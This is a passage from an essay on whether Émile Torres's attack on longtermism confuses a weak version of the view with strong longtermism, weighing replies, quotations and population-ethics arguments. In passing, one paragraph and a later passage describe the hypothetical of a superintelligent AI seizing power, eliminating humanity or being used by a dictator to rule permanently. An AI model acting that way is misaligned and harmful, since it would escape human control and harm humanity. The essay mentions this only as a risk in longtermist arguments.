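# Does Émile Torres's critique of longtermism conflate it with strong longtermism?

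## What longtermism claims and what Torres objects to

Longtermism is a family of views in moral philosophy which hold that people today should give serious weight to how their actions affect the world thousands or even millions of years from now. It developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Since 2021 the philosopher Émile Torres, who earlier published as Phil Torres, has argued that longtermism is a dangerous ideology. Its defenders have answered that Torres confuses a modest view with an extreme one. The dispute is over which view Torres attacks and whether anyone holds it.

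### Weak and strong longtermism

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. He first defined it as the view that the value of anything we do today depends mostly on its effect on the very long run. In 2019 he separated three ideas. "Longtermism" would mean a particular concern that the long run goes well, "strong longtermism" that long-run outcomes should concern us most, and "very strong longtermism" that their importance is overwhelming. He moved the unqualified word from the strong idea to the mild one partly because he guessed that most people would find the mild idea attractive, while he admitted that even proponents of the strong one find it unintuitive. He also noted that environmentalists and feminists do not have to believe their cause matters more than every other.

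MacAskill considered several definitions of longtermism in its mild form. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who later wrote *The Precipice* (2020), suggested leaving it almost undefined, as a philosophy especially concerned with improving the long-term future. MacAskill preferred a minimal definition, which holds that people matter equally whenever they live, that society currently favours the living, and that we should correct this and help the long-run future go well. The philosopher Hilary Greaves proposed a weaker claim, that the value of an outcome does not depend on when it happens. MacAskill thought this too broad, because a person could accept it and still believe that nobody can do anything useful about the far future. His own definition excludes economists who discount future wellbeing by 1.5 per cent a year merely because it lies in the future, but it allows a parent to put her own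 child first.

In November 2021 he settled on a simpler definition of longtermism as the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time". This wording has since become standard, and Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) use it to introduce their Oxford volume, *Essays on Longtermism*. Torres's critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, define the word the same way. This is weak longtermism, which treats the long-term future as one key priority among others. The wording came a month after Torres's best-known essay, but the weak definition had already been circulating for two years.

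Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define strong longtermism more exactly in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that nothing about what we do now matters more than its effect on the far future. They split this view into an axiological thesis, about which options are best, and a deontic thesis, about what we ought to do.

The axiological thesis covers only "the most important decision situations facing agents today". Greaves and MacAskill have in mind a society deciding how to spend money on any cause it likes, an individual making the same decision, and an individual choosing a career. In those situations, they argue, two things hold:

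- (i) Any option that comes close to the best overall (a "near-best" option) comes close to the best for the far future too.
- (ii) Every near-best option also does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The far future begins surprisingly far from now, say in a century, and the thesis concerns benefits as estimated at the time of the decision, not as they turn out. If (i) is true, a donor can find the best options by looking at far-future effects first. If (ii) is true, those effects also account for most of the benefit of the options the donor finds. Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for near-future benefits. Bednets save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They argue that $100 spent on the far future can do many times more expected good.

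The definition has changed since Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft. In that draft, the thesis applied to "a wide class of decision situations" and had a single condition, that the best option is among the fairly small group of options with the best effects on the very long run. It did not specify how much of the option's value came from the long run, as clause (ii) now does. The later thesis therefore applies more narrowly, but its conditions are stricter. Torres quotes the 2019 draft's remark that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

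A person can accept the axiological thesis and still reject the deontic one, for instance by holding that nobody has to do the most good available. Greaves and MacAskill connect the two by arguing that any plausible moral theory will require a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. They do not assume consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right. The condition about constraints matters a good deal for Torres's argument.

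Longtermists do not use the word "longtermism" consistently. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter of the same Oxford volume, Greaves and Tarsney say they will call strong longtermism "simply longtermism". The Forum post *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* named Ord and MacAskill as typical of the strong camp. Its author later added notes pointing to comments from both men and conceded having argued against a weak version of the opposing case. There is therefore precedent for reading "longtermism" in the strong sense, but the two views still differ, and an objection to one does not necessarily apply to the other.

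### Existential risk and total utilitarianism

An existential risk, another important term in the dispute, is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, coined the phrase in 2002. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, but a nuclear war that killed most people and left survivors able to rebuild would not.

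Much then depends on what "potential" means. Torres objects that Bostrom counts any future short of technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, so that a humanity which lived contentedly on Earth and never developed further would have failed. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), one of the earliest replies, Haydn Belfield points out that Ord departs from Bostrom by leaving open what humanity's potential is. Ord proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would decide what to do with its future before it took up radical enhancement or large-scale space settlement. Belfield argues that if people then chose to stay human and stay on Earth, longtermists would not have to regard the choice as a loss.

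Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing. Suppose one world has ten billion people with a wellbeing of 5 each, and another has twenty billion people at 4 each. The totals are 50 billion and 80 billion, so the second world is better, although everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the first. On this view, adding happy people improves the world, so the number of people who might one day live matters enormously. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a total utilitarian should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Greaves and MacAskill also assume total utilitarianism when they begin their calculations, but they list it among their "inessential assumptions" and maintain that the argument survives without it.

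### Torres's argument

Torres came to the subject as a former longtermist who had published a book in defence of the general idea. The critique runs through these texts:

- *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, a mini-book from early 2021, attacks longtermism "of the Bostrom / Toby Ord variety" and takes its title from Bostrom's phrase for how wars and plagues look from the standpoint of humankind as a whole.
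- *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, which the magazine Current Affairs published in July 2021, presents longtermism as a secular religion that excuses the rich from worrying much about climate change and global poverty.
- In October 2021 Torres, in *Against longtermism*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".
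- In August 2022 Torres (2022) told readers of Salon that longtermism is a quasi-religious worldview centred on digital people, meaning hypothetical conscious minds that run on computers.
- From 2023, and in a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in the journal First Monday in April 2024, Torres treated longtermism as one part of TESCREAL, a bundle that also takes in transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and effective altruism.

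The texts of 2021 share an argument, though Torres does not number its steps. It can be put like this:

1. For longtermists, the supreme moral aim is to fulfil humanity's long-term potential.
2. That potential consists of enhanced or digital posthumans spread through space, in the greatest possible numbers, because each additional happy life adds to the total of value.
3. Compared with so large a good, any suffering that leaves the potential intact is negligible.
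4. An aim that outweighs everything else can justify extreme acts.

Torres concludes that longtermism is dangerous, and more so as powerful people take it up.

Critics who accuse Torres of mistaking weak longtermism for strong reject premise 1. In Current Affairs, Torres describes the fulfilment of our potential as the "ultimate aim" toward which humanity and every individual must strive. A weak longtermist has no such aim and ranks the far future among several priorities. The premise also goes further than strong longtermism as Greaves and MacAskill define it. Their thesis concerns a few kinds of decision and the value of far-future effects, whatever those turn out to be, and does not include a potential that humanity has to fulfil. Torres's wording is weaker in the Salon article, where bringing digital people into existence is "one of our most important moral obligations", roughly the rank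 a weak longtermist gives the future. The complaint that Torres confuses weak and strong longtermism therefore has little force against that article, where the dispute is about digital people.

Premise 2 contains several claims, so it draws several separate accusations of conflation. Belfield accuses Torres of mistaking longtermism for technological utopianism, the ideal of a future of enhanced or digital posthumans spread through space, and of tying it to digital people in particular and to total utilitarianism. He argues that a longtermist can start from virtue ethics, conservatism or obligations to the past, and that the case holds even if humanity never leaves Earth and lasts only as long as an average mammalian species. But he also grants that many of the criticisms "strike true" against Bostrom, who does think the posthuman future desirable. Premise 2 therefore describes a view that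 a leading longtermist has held, but how far it describes other longtermists remains open. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes a similar complaint about Torres's later work, saying that Torres writes as though anyone who believes one of the seven doctrines believes them all.

Torres illustrates premise 3 with a comparison in the Aeon essay: from the cosmic standpoint, a climate disaster that cut the human population by 75 per cent for two thousand years would matter as much as a stubbed toe at the age of two matters to a man of ninety. The reply is that Torres treats ranking a harm below something else as dismissing it, when the harm can rank lower and still be immensely important. Greaves and MacAskill write that their thesis "makes only comparative claims", and they deny that the good we can do in the near future is small in any absolute sense. That answers the charge that longtermists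 must think present suffering trivial. It does less to answer a practical worry that Torres also raises, because money is limited and a cause that keeps ranking lower will tend to go unfunded, however important everyone agrees it is.

Premise 4 is the most serious and has two readings. On the first, longtermism implies that atrocities would be right if they protected the far future. Belfield reports Torres's example of destroying Germany with nuclear weapons to prevent human extinction. Critics answer that Torres here conflates longtermism with consequentialism, or with fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough good can always outweigh a certain, finite good. Belfield calls the Germany case a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, and longtermists need not be consequentialists. Greaves and MacAskill's argument also leaves such cases aside. They compare near-future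 benefits with far-future benefits "attainable without net near-future harm", and they move from what is best to what we ought to do only when no serious constraint stands in the way. However, neither condition prohibits atrocities. The axiological thesis would not rule out a terrible act for someone who accepts their ranking of outcomes and recognises no constraints on pursuing the best one.

The second reading is a prediction about people. Announcing the mini-book, Torres writes that longtermist ideas "may in the future be used to justify atrocities", especially if they spread. This could be true even if the doctrine, properly stated, implies nothing of the kind, because people have often done harm in the name of doctrines they misread. But the prediction needs evidence about how believers behave when they have power. Current Affairs offers mainly remarks by the technology investors Jaan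 Tallinn, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, who play down climate change or rank it below other dangers. Those remarks support a charge of neglect, which is premise 3, much better than they support a fear of atrocity.

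## Which longtermism does Torres attack?

Torres's critics on the Effective Altruism Forum agree that Torres misdescribes longtermism, but they disagree about how. In their main replies, they draw different distinctions and make surprisingly little use of the one between weak and strong longtermism.

### Where the replies draw the line

Haydn Belfield wrote first. His *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* is dated 8 March 2021, before either of the magazine essays, and answers the mini-book. He distinguishes older longtermist writing from newer. Many of the criticisms fit Bostrom, he says, but Ord, Greaves and MacAskill have since restated the view in ways that escape them. He extends this to policy. Torres had argued that longtermism justifies mass surveillance, which Bostrom has explored as a defence against individuals who might misuse advanced technology. Belfield answers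 that Bostrom has the wrong threat in mind. Armed forces and large companies have produced most of the dangers so far, so watching every citizen would achieve little. (The Forum banned Torres for a year in 2021 for rude comments under Belfield's post, a decision that its moderators said had nothing to do with Torres's academic work.)

Belfield's line does not separate weak from strong longtermism, because he puts Greaves and MacAskill, who defend the strong view, on the safe side of it. In March 2021, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" was still circulating as the 2019 draft, which described short-run effects as tie-breakers.

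Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied at greater length to the Current Affairs and Aeon essays. She starts from the weak definition and objects that Torres never clearly defines longtermism and misses how much longtermists differ. In Aeon, Torres breaks humanity's "potential" down into transhumanism (the use of technology to enhance human beings), expansion into space, and a morality close to total utilitarianism. Balwit accepts that some longtermists want all this. She says that others would be happy with a peaceful humanity that stayed on Earth for the next billion years, and that longtermists agree far more about what to avoid than about what to aim for.

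Her complaint about definitions is only partly fair. Torres does say in Aeon that longtermism "as proposed by Bostrom and Beckstead" goes well beyond caring about the long term. (Nick Beckstead is a philosopher whose 2013 doctoral thesis is an early statement of the view.) Torres also defines longtermism, though only one version of it, by giving its central dogma that nothing matters more than fulfilling our potential.

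Another employee of the same institute accuses Torres of conflation most directly, saying that Torres has confused longtermism with the technological utopianism that some early and well-known longtermists overemphasised. The writer asks why Torres passed over the definitions MacAskill had published in 2019, which are supposed to be closer to plain concern for future generations. But the first definition on the writer's own list, that long-run effects are the most important determinant of the value of what we do, is the strong view or something very near it.

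The same thing happens when the writer tries to show that longtermism does not need a utopia. The writer says that a lover of natural beauty and a committed transhumanist could agree that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very long future. The example does separate longtermism from utopianism, but the view the two share is strong longtermism. The writer names strong longtermism several times and notes that it differs from longtermism in MacAskill's sense, but does not accuse Torres of confusing the two.

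So none of the three replies relies on the distinction between weak and strong longtermism. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* does, but it uses the distinction to criticise strong longtermists, not to answer Torres. Anyone arguing that Torres conflates the two has to piece the case together from Balwit's definition and a few remarks elsewhere.

Balwit and her colleague are more convincing about technological utopianism, though they overstate their case. Torres quotes Ord's warning that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". Balwit replies that Ord objects only to closing off the choice permanently, and the word "forever" supports her reading. Her colleague points instead to the word "may", which leaves open whether longtermists need transhumanism at all. But Ord adds that we would be giving up the greater part of our potential, which suggests he has some idea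 of where most of the value lies.

### Torres's account of the target

Torres answered Balwit by reproducing her text and commenting between the paragraphs. The commentary stops partway, with a promise to address the second half the following week, so it does not cover her sections on utilitarianism or on whether longtermism could justify harm.

Torres says there that the target was always the sort of longtermism found in Bostrom's work and in recent publications by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill, and that both essays say so repeatedly. Torres even accepts the label "longtermist", provided it does not mean the sort that could supply reasons to bomb Germany. Torres then writes that one should care about the long term without being a longtermist, and later gives a reason for not being one, "contra-Balwit's claim". These statements are consistent only if "longtermist" has a mild sense in some of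 them and a stronger sense in the others. Critics can fairly reply that they were complaining about this ambiguity. A reader who saw the unqualified word in the Aeon essay's headline claim would not know that Torres also accepts a harmless form of longtermism.

Torres distinguishes caring about future people if they exist from wanting as many of them as possible to exist. Believing that nobody should leave nuclear waste for people living 5,000 years from now is different from regretting that vast numbers of digital people might never be created. Torres illustrates the difference with two characters. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will go off in exactly 1,000 years and kill a million people. Suzy builds a technology that in 1,000 years will prevent a million people from being born. A total utilitarian counts the two losses as equal if the lives lost and the lives prevented would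 have contained the same wellbeing. Torres thinks the two losses are nothing alike. Many moral theories would permit torturing Joey to save his victims, given perfect knowledge of the plot, but Torres would never allow anyone to torture Suzy.

Torres calls the views that want more people the "stronger" versions of longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill use "strong" differently, and a view can be strong in either sense without being strong in the other. In the introduction to their 2019 draft, they say that strong longtermism holds even if one sets aside every measure that would increase the future population. Someone could therefore accept their thesis and care only about how well life goes for whoever will exist.

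Torres's objections can also apply to weak longtermists. Balwit defines longtermism weakly, yet she asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth has become sterile, and she says that part of the tragedy would be that nobody was left to enjoy music or a joke. Torres flatly denies this, arguing that people who are never born miss nothing. That objection applies to Balwit despite her modest definition. Much of what Torres dislikes is a belief about the value of creating people, which a weak longtermist may hold and a strong one may lack.

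Torres also insists on criticising ideas, not anybody's conduct. Balwit pointed out that longtermists study climate change and have helped to send millions of dollars to climate charities. Torres replies that neither essay says longtermists do not care about the climate, and wonders whether Balwit means the same people by "longtermists". Torres's complaint is that, on the theory, a climate disaster short of an existential catastrophe deserves little of a limited budget. This is a fair answer to a defence based on longtermists' good behaviour. But Torres also predicts that the theory will lead powerful people to do terrible things, which is a claim about conduct. If Torres does not count longtermists' donations as evidence for the theory, the remarks of a few investors should be treated as weak evidence against it.

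Balwit also objects that Torres reads academic papers as if they were policy advice. Torres replies, more convincingly, that the study of existential risk is meant to change the world as well as describe it. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, write that much of what society now prioritises would change if it adopted their view, and that "we ought to be doing a lot more for the far future".

Torres's later writing varies in its target. In the Salon article of August 2022, Torres defines longtermism, without distinguishing varieties, as a worldview shaped by transhumanism and utilitarian ethics. A year later, Torres qualified the term again in an essay with the philosopher Rupert Read, *radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* (Read and Torres 2023). The newsletter that published the essay introduced it as a warning about "dangerously seductive, radical forms of longtermism".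 The critics had asked for roughly this qualification, but the same introduction also describes longtermism, without the word "radical", as at odds with long-term thinking.

A March 2026 version of Wikipedia's article *Émile P. Torres* reports a more basic disagreement. Torres holds that human extinction would not be bad in itself if it happened without violence, for instance through falling birth rates. Anyone who thinks, as Balwit does, that extinction is a tragedy partly because of the people who would never live must reject this view, even if they give the far future low priority.

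### Three disputed quotations

Balwit's other main charge is selective quotation. If she is right, Torres's target may not exist even in the writings that Torres names.

Balwit's first example comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", the value lost by delaying the settlement of space. Torres quotes Bostrom as making the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", but leaves out the start of the sentence, "For standard utilitarians". Balwit says that Bostrom was working out what follows from a theory he does not hold, since he is not a consequentialist. Torres replies that the essays criticise the position Bostrom sets out and not Bostrom himself, that the philosopher Peter Singer discusses Bostrom's "view" in the same way, and that the argument depends on utilitarianism in any case.

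The reply does not make the quotation accurate. In the full sentence, Bostrom claims that utilitarianism has a certain consequence, and people who reject utilitarianism can agree with that claim. Without its opening words, the sentence reads as his instruction to everybody. Torres reuses the phrase later in the same commentary, again without the qualifier.

Torres could have cited better evidence. Singer quotes a passage in which Bostrom warns against frittering away altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" when work on existential safety would do far more good. That passage is also conditional, but on how much good the work does rather than on whether the reader is a utilitarian.

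Balwit makes a similar complaint about Torres's use of Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres omits the next line, where Bostrom adds that perhaps we should view such a collapse and an existential catastrophe alike as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres answers that this phrase plays almost no part in Bostrom's reasoning, whereas the concept of existential risk plays a large one. The omitted line shows that Bostrom was not indifferent to the massacre, but not that he would spend much to prevent it.

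The second disputed quotation is the sentence in which Greaves and MacAskill say that we can often "simply ignore" the effects of an action in its first 100 or even 1,000 years. Torres quoted it accurately in Current Affairs. It comes from the 2019 draft, where Greaves and MacAskill back it with some simple arithmetic. Suppose that two actions differ in value by an average of ΔS per year over the short run, which lasts *t* years, and by ΔL per year over the rest of a future that ends at year *T*. The total difference between them is

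*t* · ΔS + (*T* − *t*) · ΔL.

If the short run is 100 years and civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, the expected length of the long run is about ten million years, or 100,000 times the short run. A difference in long-run effects therefore outweighs a difference in short-run effects if it is more than a hundred-thousandth as large per year. The sentence about ignoring the first century is a shortcut for ranking options, and it depends on real actions being able to make a long-run difference that large, which Greaves and MacAskill go on to argue they can.

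A Forum commenter thought the wording was dangerous because readers might conclude that a 0.1 per cent improvement in humanity's prospects would justify an atrocity today, and said Greaves and MacAskill should revise it. Another user pointed out that they already had. The new version is dated June 2021, a month before the Current Affairs essay, so Torres was quoting an outdated draft.

Greaves and MacAskill replaced the old sentence with the claim that, where their thesis holds, an agent can identify the near-best options by looking at far-future effects first. The new version no longer mentions a thousand years or tie-breakers, and it covers a narrower range of decisions, but the method is much the same. They also changed their description of neglecting the long-run future from a "grave moral error" in 2019 to a "serious mistake".

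Greaves and MacAskill also address the commenter's fear in a footnote to the 2021 paper about the French Revolution. They deny that the guillotine would be justified even if the Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic in the long run. They say that prohibitions on such acts may be absolute or close to it, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good. Torres does not discuss the change between versions of the paper in the commentary on Balwit. When Balwit objects that Torres omits the assumptions behind the paper's conclusions, Torres replies only that Greaves and MacAskill make the case for longtermism and that the essays criticise that case.

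The third quotation comes from Beckstead's thesis. He writes that by ordinary humanitarian standards, saving a life in a rich country and saving one in a poor country are about equally important. But he argues that rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so saving a life there may have larger effects on later generations. He now finds it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important", other things being equal. In Current Affairs, Torres used the passage to argue that longtermism could lend support to white supremacy.

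Balwit objects that Torres took three sentences from a 198-page thesis, that Beckstead values all lives equally in themselves, and that other things are not equal, because a donation goes much further in a poor country. Beckstead was also giving thousands of dollars to fight global poverty as a graduate student. Torres replies that none of this answers the criticism. The essays never said that Beckstead thought some lives were worth more in themselves, Torres says, and a theory that puts the rich first even "in theory" has gone wrong. Torres adds that if a theory implied we should kill babies, practical obstacles to doing so would not make the theory any better.

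Balwit is right that the passage recommends very little in practice. But the comparison follows from Beckstead's general view together with his empirical claim about innovation. That general view, which Balwit quotes in Beckstead's defence, is that "what matters most" is doing what is best for the path our descendants follow over millions, billions and trillions of years. This is strong longtermism under another name. A weak longtermist could weigh the innovation against fairness, or against the greater need of the poor, and need not reach Beckstead's ranking. The difference between weak and strong longtermism matters more for this quotation than for the other two.

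### Who holds the strong view

Greaves and MacAskill openly endorse strong longtermism. On the first page of their 2019 draft, they accept longtermism in the mild sense and then "go further". In 2021 they still call strong longtermism a matter "of the utmost importance".

Greaves and MacAskill list what they see as the weakest points in their case for strong longtermism: the figures for how much good a given sum can do for the far future, our ignorance of long-run consequences, and the worry that the argument is fanatical. They are also more cautious about the deontic thesis, which concerns what we ought to do, than about the claim concerning what is best. They conclude only that the deontic thesis "might well be true" even if consequentialism is false. Torres tends to leave these reservations out. Still, Greaves and MacAskill endorse strong longtermism, since they argue for it in their own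 names and want society to adopt it.

Ord is harder to classify. Torres counts him among the targets and notes that he praised Beckstead's thesis as one of the most important contributions to the literature, but he could praise the thesis without accepting all of it. In *The Precipice* Ord says that readers need not approach existential risk through longtermism. He argues that an existential catastrophe would be horrific by familiar moral standards, and that preventing it would be tremendously important "just in terms of lives cut short". Those passages do not commit him to the strong view. Bostrom is even harder to classify, because the papers that Torres quotes most predate MacAskill's proposal of the term "longtermism" by years. Belfield's division is backwards on this question, because the newer writers include the clearest strong longtermists.

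The weak view could still be a public front for the strong one, and Torres comes close to saying so. Torres calls Balwit's definition "very misleading" and blames the view's "leading evangelists" for it, pointing out that in the source she cites, MacAskill says that anyone who wants to do the most good should focus on improving the very long-run future. MacAskill's account of how he chose the word "longtermism" gives this suspicion some support, since he gave the unqualified name to the milder idea partly because he expected more people to like it.

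But he explained that choice in public, and in the same post he gave the stronger idea its own name. He and Greaves then used that name in the title of their paper. Newcomers may well meet the mild version first and not realise that the people recommending it believe something more demanding. That is a reasonable complaint about how longtermists introduce their ideas, but it doesn't show that they conceal them.

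## Does longtermism need total utilitarianism, digital people or fanaticism?

Belfield and Balwit deny that weak longtermism depends on total utilitarianism, digital people or fanaticism. If it did, an objection to any of those ideas would apply to every longtermist, and Torres could dismiss the charge of conflation. Belfield and Balwit are mostly right about weak longtermism, but some of their arguments do not support strong longtermism.

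### Total utilitarianism

In Aeon, Torres describes longtermism as "utilitarianism repackaged" and treats longtermists' denials as a way of deflecting criticism. Balwit replies that neither she nor Bostrom is a utilitarian. She and Belfield point to other foundations that Ord offers in *The Precipice*, including conservatism, obligations to the past and virtue ethics, none of which requires adding up happy lives. A conservative wants to keep what earlier generations built. Someone who feels indebted to those generations may think it wrong to end their work, and a virtue ethicist can call a civilisation reckless if it gambles with its survival.

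For the same reason, these arguments do not get stronger as the possible future gets bigger. A debt to our ancestors is no greater if ten trillion people might follow us than if ten billion might. Strong longtermism is a claim about how much more good we can do in the far future than in the near future, so its defenders need a way to measure that good. Ord's alternatives support treating the long-term future as a key priority, but they leave open whether it outweighs everything else.

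Greaves and MacAskill argue for strong longtermism differently, starting from total utilitarianism and then changing their assumptions to see whether the conclusion survives. They argue that risk aversion strengthens it, because they mostly recommend preventing catastrophes, and that much the same is true of views that give extra weight to the worse-off. The conclusion is harder to defend under different views in population ethics, which deals with the value of creating people. They accept that the far-future benefits of preventing extinction may exceed the best near-future benefits "only conditional on controversial population axiologies".

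Balwit's case of universal sterility depends on this point. Torres responds with the example of Jack, a merely possible person who could have been born twenty years ago but now never will be, because the egg and sperm no longer exist. Nobody mourns Jack, and Torres adds that losing a best friend is nothing like Jack's never being born, whereas a total utilitarian has to treat the two losses as equal if the lives would have been equally good and nobody else is affected.

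The intuition about Jack is hard to resist, but he is one missing person in a world full of people. Someone can feel no grief for him and still think that a world with nobody left in it would be worse, perhaps for the reasons Ord takes from our obligations to the past. Torres therefore weakens Balwit's explanation more than her verdict that sterility would be tragic. Her explanation is that billions of people would miss the good things in life, which is also true of Jack.

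Torres's position is close to a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. If humanity died out painlessly, the people who were never born would not be worse off, because they would not exist. But a strict version of this view causes difficulties for Torres as well as for any kind of longtermism. Who exists depends on which egg met which sperm, so anything that changes when people conceive also changes who is born. A few centuries after a major policy, almost everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without it.

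Suppose we bury nuclear waste carelessly and people fall ill 5,000 years from now. If we had been careful, other people would have lived instead. Those who fall ill would never have existed, so on the strict view our choice was not worse for any of them. Torres believes we should not leave our waste to such people, but that is hard to explain on the strict view. Greaves and MacAskill raise the same problem about climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any climate policy will change who those people are.

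A "wide" person-affecting view avoids the problem. On this view, we match the people in one possible future with people in the other, even if they are different individuals, and compare how well the two groups fare. Careless disposal is then worse, but Jack's absence is still no loss. This is roughly the result Torres wants, and it gives weak longtermists a reason to care about the far future without total utilitarianism.

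Strong longtermism can also hold on a wide view, though it would support fewer causes. Greaves and MacAskill rely here on the example of artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain. They fear that such a system might seize power, or that a dictator might use one to make a regime permanent. In either case, a large population could exist for millions of years, and work done now could affect how well those people live. On this view, deflecting asteroids would lose most of its far-future value, but preventing a permanent tyranny would not.

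Even a wide view may not be enough if a moral theory limits when small benefits to many people can together outweigh a large benefit to one. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, argues that longtermism conflicts with plausible limits of this kind. A grant to reduce extinction risk improves each future person's prospects only minutely, whereas a bednet can greatly improve one child's. Greaves and MacAskill answer that such limits would excuse too much. In their example, a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to do very little for any particular person, yet may still have had a duty to fight. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, which may make the examples a poor guide to choosing between the near and far future.

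Balwit's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute concedes more, finding it plausible that closer study will show some form of utilitarianism to be essential to longtermism, though not necessarily total utilitarianism. Philosophers are still studying the alternatives. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, lists separate studies of longtermism under person-affecting views, risk aversion and limits on adding up benefits.

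Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends much more on the assumption that wellbeing counts equally whenever it occurs, which Torres does not dispute. They say that even a modest discount on future wellbeing would defeat their argument. At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about a three-millionth of a life today.

### Digital people

Estimates of the future population depend heavily on whether they include space settlement and digital people. In the most modest scenario that Greaves and MacAskill consider, humanity stays on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammalian species lasts, with ten billion lives in each century. That makes a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) future people. Digital people on Earth would raise the total to 10¹⁸. If humanity settled the Milky Way, there could be 10³⁶ biological people, or 10⁴⁵ people if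 digital life is possible. Longtermists can therefore reach astronomical numbers through space settlement without assuming digital people.

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is an expected 10²⁴ future lives. An expected value multiplies each possible total by its probability and adds the results, so a small chance of a huge future dominates the estimate. A 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would contribute 10³² lives by itself. Greaves and MacAskill understand why this might bother people and repeat their calculations with lower estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ lives.

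The basic sum is simple:

expected lives gained = reduction in the probability of extinction × number of future lives.

A reduction of one millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸. Multiplied by 10¹⁴ lives, that is worth a million lives. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, the same reduction is worth 80.

In Current Affairs, Torres uses this sum in an example with two buttons. One would save a million living people, and the other would make it very slightly more likely that 10¹⁴ unborn people will exist. Torres says that Greaves and MacAskill would have to toss a coin. Torres is right on their assumptions, and the example works without digital people, since 10¹⁴ is the figure for biological humans on Earth. But someone who counts only living people will find the first button 12,500 times better. The example is a forceful objection to counting possible lives as equal to actual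 ones, and it does not affect longtermists who don't count them that way.

The short, Earth-bound future that Belfield describes seems to be enough for weak longtermism, because trillions of people surely make the future a key priority. Strong longtermism requires comparing the good that money could do for the future with the good it could do now. Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many lives, or benefits of equal value, $100 would buy in each of three areas. Their benchmark is bednets, which save 0.025 lives per $100.

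| Spending | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, only AI safety saves more lives per dollar than bednets. Belfield also considers a humanity that stays on Earth until the planet becomes uninhabitable, in about a billion years. At ten billion lives a century, that would mean 10¹⁷ lives. Pandemic preparedness would then save about 20 lives per $100, far more than bednets, and asteroid detection would roughly match bednets. An Earth-bound future can therefore support strong longtermism, but the 

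case depends more on AI safety the shorter that future is.

The AI figures also have the weakest support, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for them. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. If both figures were 0.001 per cent instead, $100 would save only 0.001 lives in the 10¹⁴ case, and bednets would save more. They consider those lower figures unreasonable but admit that this is contentious.

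Digital people also matter more to the AI argument than Belfield's reply suggests. The argument survives on a person-affecting view only if a large population will exist whatever happens. But if AI takes over and eliminates humanity, that population may consist almost entirely of AIs. Greaves and MacAskill answer that these AIs could well have moral status, so their wellbeing would count. A reader who rejects total utilitarianism and doubts that machines can be conscious is left mainly with the danger of a dictator who uses AI to rule humans indefinitely. That danger is serious, but it is a narrower basis for strong longtermism.

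All these estimates may be too high for another reason. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that writers have inflated the value of reducing existential risk, partly by ignoring the dangers humanity will still face after it survives the present one. Suppose that Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk this century also held for every later century. Humanity could then expect to last about six more centuries, not ten thousand. At ten billion lives a century, that is 60 billion lives, and the reduction that seemed to be worth a million lives is worth 600. Longtermists can restore the larger number, but they have to argue that the risk will fall sharply and stay low, because a high estimate of today's risk does not help them unless later centuries are much safer.

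### Fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that, for any certain good and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of winning a large enough prize is better than the certain good. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and sets no upper limit on value must accept this. If the certain good is worth *v* and the probability of winning is *p*, any prize worth more than *v*/*p* is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand lives for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die.

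A passage by Bostrom that Torres often quotes takes this reasoning much further. Bostrom supposes that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ years of life, equivalent to 10⁵² ordinary lives, and gives this a 1 per cent chance of being correct. He concludes that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives, or a billion lives a hundred billion times over. The correct product is

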